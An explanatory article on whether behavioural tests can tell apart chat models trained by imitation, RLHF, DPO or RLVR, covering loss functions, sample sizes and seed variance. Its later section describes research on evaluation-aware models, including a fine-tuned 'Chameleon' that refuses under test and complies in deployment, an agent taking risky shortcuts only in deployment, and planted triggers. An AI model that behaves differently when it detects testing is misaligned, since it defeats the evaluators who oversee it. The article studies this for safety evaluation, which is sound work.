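# Can behavioural evaluations tell apart models trained by different alignment processes?

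## How imitation and preference learning train a chat model

A chat model is a language model that developers first train on very large amounts of text, then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. This further training takes two main forms, and most chat models go through both. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers gather example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. In preference learning, they gather judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the model to favour the kind judged better.

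Two models with quite different training histories can earn the same score on the usual tests of chat quality, yet they may differ in how honest they are, how readily they flatter, and how consistent they are when someone tries to trick them. Behavioural evaluations, which give a model inputs and examine its outputs, are the obvious way to check for such differences, and often the only way for people outside the company that built the model.

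### From text prediction to chat

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each one from those before it. This produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, a deadline in gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same base, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

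Everything between those two models is post-training. The recipe OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022 became the standard. Its engineers first fine-tuned a base model on roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. They then had people compare answers to about 33,000 prompts and used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores how much people would like an answer. Finally, they had the fine-tuned model answer another 31,000 prompts, scored each answer with the reward model, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

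Two later methods need no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, trains directly on the compared pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a program that can check the answer, for example by recomputing a sum or running code against its tests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLVR under that name and used the order SFT, DPO, RLVR, which many open models have since copied. The Allen Institute for AI used the same order for its later family of open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents their training stage by stage, with the data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) from each stage. Researchers can use these checkpoints to see what a single stage did.

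Commercial recipes are more complicated. DeepSeek's R1 went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then SFT again on filtered answers from the resulting model, then more reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then training one final model to match their outputs, a process called distillation. The SFT stage of such a model may well come after a great deal of reinforcement learning.

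### What each method optimizes

The SFT loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer to it, and $D_{\text{demo}}$ is the collection of examples. The model's adjustable weights are $\theta$, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. It is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

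Preference learning usually relates scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The probability that a judge prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the weights that make people's actual choices most probable.

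RLHF then looks for the model that solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers that the model writes to prompts from a set $D$. The second penalises the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the checkpoint after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates because it was not trained on answers like them. RLVR also uses a reward, but replaces $r$ with a program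 that checks the answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can solve the RLHF problem on paper. The best possible model for a given reward takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that they add up to one. Turn that around and the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What is left contains no reward model at all:

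$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\,]\big)\right]$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer of a pair and $y_r$ the rejected one. To get $s_\theta(x,y)$, divide the model's probability for an answer by the reference model's and take the logarithm. It measures how far the answer has risen since the start of training, and it is negative for an answer that has become rarer. The difference between the two values of $s_\theta$ is the margin: the rise of the chosen answer minus the rise of the rejected one.

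### One pair of answers under two losses

Suppose a user asks whether it is true that people use only ten per cent of their brains. The chosen answer says no and explains why. The rejected answer says yes, and isn't it amazing. Suppose also that the model starts by giving the chosen answer a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.20, with the remaining 0.70 spread over every other possible reply. (The numbers are invented; real probabilities for whole answers are minute.) With $\beta$ set to 1 and natural logarithms, the two losses come out like this for a few places where training might take the model:

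| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Chosen doubles, rejected halves | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Both double | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Both fall, the rejected one further | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.925 | 3.00 | 0.22 |

The SFT loss depends only on the probability of the chosen answer. It is the same whether the probability of the flattering "yes" halves or doubles, because an SFT example contains no information about what to avoid. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. It doesn't change when both probabilities double, and it falls when both decrease, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

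The result in the last row is common with DPO, according to Lambert, who calls it preference displacement. The probability of both compared answers drops, and answers that nobody compared become more likely. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. (PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in most early RLHF work.) There are three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third. In the only comparison in the data, the first answer beats the second. A model that never gives the second answer, and gives the first 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time, has a perfect DPO loss. The RLHF objective rules that model out, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never gives. So DPO and RLHF can produce different models when the comparisons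 cover only a few of the possible answers, even though they share a derivation.

Learning from a difference can also move a model well past its examples. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. The starting model, a small Llama 3.2, wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, closer to the examples, as one would expect of imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two taught the model to write more headings, rather than to write three. Its average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word a new heading, though no answer in the data had more than three. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

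The same thing happens with quality in general. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset, removed every answer from models about as good as Llama 3 or better, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same prompts and chosen answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 64.5.

Two sets of answers may differ in ways that nobody meant to teach. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that DPO can pass on the sycophancy of the model that wrote the chosen answers, even when those answers don't look sycophantic.

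### Whose answers, and in what order

The source of the answers matters as well as the objective. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, and answers from any other source are off-policy. RLHF and RLVR are on-policy by construction because they repeatedly sample answers from the model, score them and update the model. Ordinary SFT is off-policy, and DPO can be either. Rafailov and colleagues first described DPO with both answers in each comparison sampled from the reference model, which makes the data nearly on-policy at the start of training. When the only comparisons available come from another source, they recommend first running SFT on the preferred answers to bring the reference model closer to the data. Xu and colleagues found that DPO performs worse when the preference data differ from the model's own outputs.

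Practice has varied on whether preference data should include answers from the model being trained. Lambert and colleagues deliberately included the model's own answers in the comparisons for Tülu 3. A year later, half of the main DPO data for Olmo 3 paired a chosen answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with a rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. That half included no answers from the Olmo model, on the theory that a clear difference between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them.

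People who compare "SFT with RLHF" have usually changed three things at once: the objective, the source of the answers, and the position of the stage in the pipeline. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls such comparisons ill-defined unless they specify where the demonstrations came from. Some methods, such as rejection sampling, could be classed as either SFT or preference learning. In rejection sampling, a developer samples many answers from the model, keeps those that a reward model scores highest, and runs plain SFT on them. The loss is an imitation loss, but the selection reflects human preferences and the data are on-policy.

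The DPO-versus-SFT comparison on weak answers is about as clean as such comparisons get, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss. DPO also used the rejected answers, which SFT did not, so some of the gap may come from the additional data.

An earlier training stage can affect how a model performs after a later one. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same RLVR stage on two versions of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, one fresh from SFT and one that had also had DPO. The average score over ten benchmarks was 71.9 without the DPO stage and 74.1 with it. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 42.7 without DPO and 50.2 with it, while on following precise instructions they were nearly equal, at 82.8 and 82.3. These are single runs, and Lambert puts the ordinary run-to-run spread of such benchmarks at between 0.25 and 1.5 points, so the difference on GPQA looks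 real, but the one on instructions could be noise.

In the InstructGPT recipe, people wrote most of the SFT answers, but today other models write most of them. The SFT data for Tülu 3, about a million examples, came largely from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which had been through preference learning themselves. A model trained only with SFT on such data imitates the results of other models' preference learning, which makes it harder to find a model made by imitation alone. If such a model flatters its users, the flattery may come entirely from the data rather than from its own training objective.

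### What a chat score measures

People usually rely on chat benchmarks to decide that two models are equally good to talk to. The best-known benchmark based on human votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors send a prompt, read two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings, much as chess does with game results, so the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so benchmarks such as MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval reports a win rate, the percentage of a fixed set of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's. Such judges are known to favour long answers, and GPT-4 to favour answers that resemble its own. AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled version to correct for the bias towards long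 answers.

A reward model and a chat benchmark are close relatives. Both reduce an answer to how often it would win a comparison, so preference learning trains a model on more or less what the benchmark measures. The published scores for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model fit that picture:

| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
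| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Safety tests | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

The chat score doubled at the DPO stage, while the safety score barely changed. RLVR then made the model considerably better at mathematics and slightly worse at chat. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the chat score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then fell to 59.8 with RLVR. Someone who looked only at the chat score would have guessed that RLVR made the model worse.

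A chat score is an average of verdicts, so it can hide differences between models. Two models can split their contests evenly because their answers are similar, or because each wins clearly on a different half of the prompts. The verdicts are also limited by what the judge knows. A voter who doesn't know the answer to a question can't mark down a confident mistake, and may well prefer it to a correct answer with hedges. The prompts are mostly ordinary requests, and users rarely push back on a correct answer, hide a harmful request in a story, or ask a model to admit that it failed a task.

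### Four behaviours as measurements

Words like "honesty" only help here if they name something one can count.

A model is honest when what it states agrees with what it otherwise treats as true. To measure this, an evaluator can ask a question neutrally, ask it again in a setting that gives the model some reason to misstate the answer, and count the contradictions. An evaluator can also compare a model's report of its own work with a log of what it did. Honesty differs from accuracy, since a model that repeats the same wrong date everywhere is mistaken, but the error does not show that it is dishonest.

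Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when doing so makes the response less accurate or the advice worse. To measure the agreeing kind, Blank and colleagues took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answers correctly, had a simulated user object to each answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. They averaged the results over 11 objections of different force, because the wording changes the rate a good deal. Using only questions that all the models get right is a sensible precaution, since it avoids counting ignorance as sycophancy.

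Robustness is how little a behaviour changes in response to things that shouldn't affect it. For example, one can measure the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, then see how far that share falls after rewording the requests, placing them in a role-play, or adding text that an attacker has optimised to prevent refusals. One can also keep the requests the same and train the model a little further on harmless data.

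Generalization is performance on inputs unlike those in training, called off-distribution inputs. To measure it in Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues split their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at until the end. The unseen set covers every skill except safety, which limits its use here. Ettinger and colleagues did something similar for precise instructions. Reinforcement learning raised their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 75.9 to 88.2 on the development test and from 28.3 to 41.6 on the unseen test. The gain was about as large on the unseen test, though the model still scored far lower there.

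### Two questions to keep apart

Finding out whether the training process causes changes in behaviour requires an experiment. Researchers would start from one base model, keep the prompts and answers as constant as possible, vary the objective, the data source or the order of stages, and then measure the four behaviours.

Even if a training process affects a model's behaviour, an evaluator who sees only that behaviour may not be able to tell which process was used. The effect may appear only on prompts that no test includes, or it may be small compared with the differences between base models. Under ideal conditions, imitation and RLHF can even produce the same model. A correct guess can also mislead, because an evaluator might recognise the SFT-trained model by GPT-4o's turns of phrase in its answers without detecting any effect of the SFT objective.

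## Limits on what a finite test can show

In one idealised case, imitation and RLHF produce exactly the same model even though they optimise different quantities, so no test can tell the results apart. Outside that case, telling them apart is still difficult because any test covers finitely many inputs and two models trained with the same recipe differ by chance.

### Two routes to the same model

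Take a single prompt and write $p(y)$ for the probability that a candidate model gives answer $y$. The RLHF objective for that prompt is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

One can now check the solution that led Rafailov and colleagues to DPO, here called $p^*$:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

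Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log(p^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Put that in place of $r(y)$ in the objective and the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second is zero when $p$ equals $p^*$ and negative otherwise, so $p^*$ is the only optimum.

Here is the calculation for a prompt with three possible answers and $\beta = 1$:

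| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reference × exp(reward) | 1.36 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Optimum (divided by the total, 2.50) | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The optimum scores 0.92 on the objective, and the reference model scores 0.70. A model that always answered C would get the highest reward but score −0.30, because the KL penalty for never giving the other two answers is 2.30.

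Now suppose a second developer has no reward model, but can sample as many answers as they like from the finished model and use them as SFT examples. The average SFT loss of a model $\pi$ on those examples is

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log \pi(y) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi)$$

$H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the examples, a measure of how varied they are. It is about 0.98 here, and training cannot reduce it. The other term reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $p^*$, so the second developer also ends up with a model that gives A 54% of the time, B 16% and C 30%, without computing a reward.

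The two models have the same distribution of answers, so no number of samples will separate them. Conversely, any model $\pi$ that SFT produces is the RLHF optimum for the reward $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, provided it never gives an answer that the reference model never gives. So even an evaluator who knew a model's exact answer probabilities for every prompt could not deduce from them alone whether its developers had used a reward. Distillation is a rough real-world version of the second developer's work.

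### What breaks the equivalence

Real SFT data are finite. With only ten examples from the optimum above, there is a 17% chance that answer B never appears, in which case a model fitted perfectly to those ten would never give it. The shortage of prompts matters more. The two models agree on prompts that the examples cover, but any differences on other prompts would come from how each network generalizes, which the derivation does not address.

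Networks also can't represent every distribution, and then the direction of the KL divergence starts to matter. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi)$, called the forward divergence, while RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p^*)$, the reverse one. The two rank imperfect matches differently. Suppose the ideal model gives either a brief answer or a detailed one, and almost never a muddle of the two, but the network is so limited that training can only produce one of two candidates:

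| | Brief | Muddle | Detailed | Forward KL (SFT) | Reverse KL (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate that commits | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Candidate that spreads | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

SFT selects the candidate that spreads its probability across the different kinds of answer, even though a third of its answers are muddled, because the forward divergence heavily penalises a model for rarely giving an answer that is common in the examples. RLHF selects the candidate that concentrates on one kind of answer and almost never gives detailed ones, because the reverse divergence heavily penalises answers that the ideal model almost never gives. Actual language models are far more flexible than these candidates, so the effect should be much weaker in them, but it is one reason to expect more variety from imitation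 than from reinforcement learning.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved related results for learning from comparisons. They compared RLHF, which trains a reward model on the comparisons and then uses it to train the chat model, with DPO, which trains the chat model directly on the comparisons. The two methods produce the same model if the reward model and the chat model can represent the same set of reward functions (the logarithm of a chat model's probability for an answer can serve as a reward) and both optimisations succeed perfectly. If the objective includes a reference model, the network must also be able to represent the best solution.

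They found a similar identity for SPIN, a method that repeatedly runs preference training with human demonstrations as the chosen answers and the model's own samples as the rejected ones. In a simplified version of SPIN, the model's own samples contribute nothing to the update on average, because their term, $\sum_y \pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, equals $\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)$, the gradient of a sum that is always 1. This leaves only the SFT update.

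These theorems suggest that sampling from the model during training should not help, because all the information about preferences comes from the people who labelled the comparisons. A reward model can lose some of that information but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction, and their results contradicted it. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to write short summaries. One group learned by DPO from the original comparisons. In the other group, each model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Both groups used the same starting SFT checkpoint, optimiser, settings and human data. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the models that learned from their own samples won by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed about that size when the researchers reduced the amount of preference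 data.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that are optimal for simple rules. If so, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as producing, and it did in two such tasks. When the summaries were only two words long, training on the model's own samples added about one point at most. It added nothing when the reward was word overlap with a single reference summary, which a judge could score only by knowing that summary. A reward model much smaller than the chat model also chose the better summaries about as well as one of equal size, as expected if judging is easy here.

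The experiment is good evidence that the theoretical equivalence doesn't hold under ordinary training, at least for summarisation. But the difference was in the win rate, the kind of score people use to match chat models. The experiment leaves open whether two models with equal win rates would differ in honesty or robustness.

### Models that agree on every tested input

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied when a test could fail to reveal that two alignment processes had produced different models.

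His framework starts from an evaluation regime $E$, or test protocol, which can produce only a finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$ of histories (sequences of inputs and replies). A hypothesis $\theta$ specifies how the model behaves in every possible history, tested or not. It determines $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$, the probability of reply $a$ given the history $h$ and anything else $z$ that the model can pick up from its context.

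In this framework, a model is evaluation-aware if its replies depend on some variable $Z$ that carries information about $E$, whether the model is being tested. Formally, $I(Z;E)>0$, where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero only when the two variables are independent. The model doesn't have to reason about tests. A model that refuses more often when prompts are neatly formatted is evaluation-aware if test prompts tend to be neater than real ones. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this kind of fragility from a strategic response to being tested, but his results cover both because they can produce identical behaviour.

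Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under $E$ if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. A hypothesis is verifiable under $E$ if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour only on the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- Some of the possible models can make their replies depend on $z$.
- There are two different hypotheses that agree on all of $\mathcal{H}_E$ and disagree somewhere outside it.

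No test with protocol $E$ can tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a tested history is a product with one factor for each of the evaluator's inputs and one for each of the model's replies, averaged over the values of $z$ that can occur in the test. Every factor is the same under both hypotheses, so the probability is too. Any score computed from the histories therefore has the same distribution under both, and any rule for guessing which model produced a history does no better than chance.

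The proof is sound, but its conclusion that tests can't tell the two models apart follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which is that the models behave the same on every test and differently elsewhere. This assumption can hold even if neither model can tell when it is being evaluated. For example, a model that gives bad advice only about Portuguese inheritance law fits the assumption if no test includes that subject.

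Awareness of testing undermines the usual remedy, which is to draw test prompts at random from real use. If a model ignores signs of testing, a random sample gives an upper limit on how often it misbehaves in use. If it responds to them, the same prompt can get different replies in the test and in use, and the limit no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro shows that, when test and real use are equally likely, the rate of any given reply can differ between them by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$, where $I(Z;R)$ is the information that a cue $Z$ carries about the regime $R$ (test or real use). A cue that allows a correct guess about the regime 57% of the time, rather than 50%, carries about 0.01 units of information (in natural logarithms), so the rates could differ by up to 14 percentage points. A cue that fully reveals the regime makes the bound larger than 1, so it rules out nothing. Current models can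 often tell tests from ordinary use, so this is a practical concern.

In one simulation, agents cross a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes risky shortcuts when guardrails are sparse. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. More test episodes of the same kind would never have exposed the second agent, but a single batch of layouts without guardrails would have done so almost at once.

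Santos-Grueiro also built a language model with such a switch, which he calls the Chameleon. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on about 1,500 examples. Each prompt appeared in two versions, and the correct output was a label meaning "refuse" when the opening instructions announced an evaluation and one meaning "comply" when they announced deployment. On new prompts with the same opening instructions, the model gave the right label every time.

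He then reworded the opening instructions while keeping their meaning. The model gave the right label in 15.9% of 2,880 trials and neither label in two thirds of them. It answered "refuse" in 458 of the 1,440 trials whose instructions implied a test and in 501 of the 1,440 whose instructions implied deployment, and it answered "comply" only once. The rewording almost entirely removed the difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in use, which means that the model had learned to respond to particular phrases and had not learned a general ability to behave differently in the two settings.

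The Chameleon shows that a switch can exist in a language model, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary training does. Its training data contained only the switch, with each prompt paired with opposite labels, unlike any normal set of demonstrations or preferences. An unmodified Llama model doesn't answer in these labels, so the Chameleon stands in for a hidden difference but would be detectable in a real comparison. Santos-Grueiro takes the ease of training it as a sign that networks' general tendency towards simple solutions won't rule out such switches. That is fair, but a solution that is easy to learn when the data require it can still be rare when they don't. Since SFT alone produced both of the Chameleon's behaviours, the experiment provides no evidence about whether imitation or preference learning is more likely to create a hidden switch.

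A follow-up paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), argues that harder adversarial testing won't settle the question as long as models can recognise the tests. Santos-Grueiro trained models to make it harder to tell from their internal activations whether they were being evaluated or deployed. This reduced failures that depended on the setting, with no measurable loss of usefulness. In some models with a planted trigger, though, the bad behaviour faded while the setting could still be read from the activations.

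Despite the theorem, an evaluator can show that two actual models differ by finding one kind of input on which their answers reliably diverge. But no finite test can establish that they behave alike everywhere.

### The same recipe run twice

A difference between two models may not be caused by a difference in their training processes. Training involves random choices, such as the initial values of new weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices, and changing it produces another model from the same training process.

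In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On held-out sentences like those in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

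The researchers then used a test designed so that shortcuts would fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will get this wrong. On such swaps of subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. On sentences with an added prepositional phrase, it ranged from 4% to 76%. If two of these models had been trained by different methods and happened to score at the two extremes, the gap would have looked like a large effect of method.

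Results varied less on passive sentences, where all 100 models failed, with accuracies between 0% and 4%. Where behaviour did vary more, the models seem to have learned distinct solutions rather than slight variations on one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that handled word order and the models that ignored it lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

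D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in several fields. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may still behave differently on other kinds of data, because nothing in the training favoured one over another. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

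D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT's larger version five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models' ratings all had correlations with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. Their reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations, measured by its correlation with actual employment statistics, varied far more, from 0.3 to 0.7. On a separate benchmark of stereotypes, the five pretrained copies' scores spanned 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data. They conclude that one stress-test result describes one checkpoint, and that claims about a learning method require testing several seeds.

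Some of the apparent variation between seeds is an artefact of small tests. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on fine-tuning the base and large versions of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The base version's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over the whole population of sentences from which the test set was drawn. Most of the variation therefore came from which particular test items each model got wrong. For the large version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality.

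All of these are small models that choose among labels, not chat models. For chat models, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. The existing results are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes groups of five fine-tunings that differed only in their seeds. In the most variable group, based on a Llama model with a billion parameters, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning still raised harmfulness in every case, so the effect was much larger than the variation between seeds, though its size was uncertain.

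Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences in accuracy between training recipes. They then trained one recipe three times with different seeds and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain. It was also larger than the usual margin of error of 3.4 points, which reflects only the choice of 1,000 test questions. All three models still reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which the original models never did, so a behaviour can be stable across seeds even when accuracy is not.

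Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of random seeds in safety-trained chat models, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave 150 small models the same SFT and DPO safety training and recorded how often each failed to refuse some 3,200 disguised harmful requests. For pairs that shared a pretrained base and differed only in the post-training seed, failure rates correlated at 0.984 across prompts. Pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered this only to 0.779. Which requests succeed therefore depends largely on chance differences between pretraining runs.

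Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in models' overall failure rate to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed, though the uncertainty on each share is wide. Starting both alignment processes from the same base model removes the first two sources, but this isn't possible when an evaluator is comparing two companies' finished products.

Repeated runs can also show that an effect of the training process is real. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned to describe in words what its own internal activations represent. The researchers compared the model after SFT and after DPO for each of five seeds. DPO raised the score for getting the gist right by 0.089 on average, and the standard deviation of that gain was only 0.010. Comparing the two stages within each seed is efficient because any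 effect the seed has on both stages equally cancels out.

### How many trials and how many models

Even without any variation between seeds, an evaluator needs enough trials to distinguish two rates. Suppose a behaviour occurs at rate $p_1$ in one model and $p_2$ in the other, with average $\bar p$. The usual formula for the number of independent trials per model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

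The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For some typical rates the formula gives:

| True rates in the two models | Trials needed per model |
|---|---|
| 12% and 32% | about 66 |
| 10% and 15% | about 690 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

An evaluator can confirm in an afternoon that two models differ greatly in a common behaviour, such as giving way when a user objects. Differences in rare behaviours are much harder to confirm, even when one model shows the behaviour twice as often as the other. A model that produces no failures in 1,000 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of producing none. At a million requests a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures daily.

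The trials must be independent, and repeated answers to one prompt are not. If an evaluator collects 20 answers to each of 100 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 190 answers to separate prompts. Testing many behaviours also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 unrelated comparisons between identical models, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference.

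These counts are enough to decide whether two particular models differ. A claim about the processes that made them also has to allow for seeds, and more prompts won't help with that. Suppose a behaviour occurs about 20% of the time and its rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between two processes is then:

| Design | Margin of error |
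|---|---|
| One model per process, 1,000 prompts each | ±9.0 points |
| One model per process, unlimited prompts | ±8.3 points |
| Five models per process, 200 prompts each | ±5.1 points |

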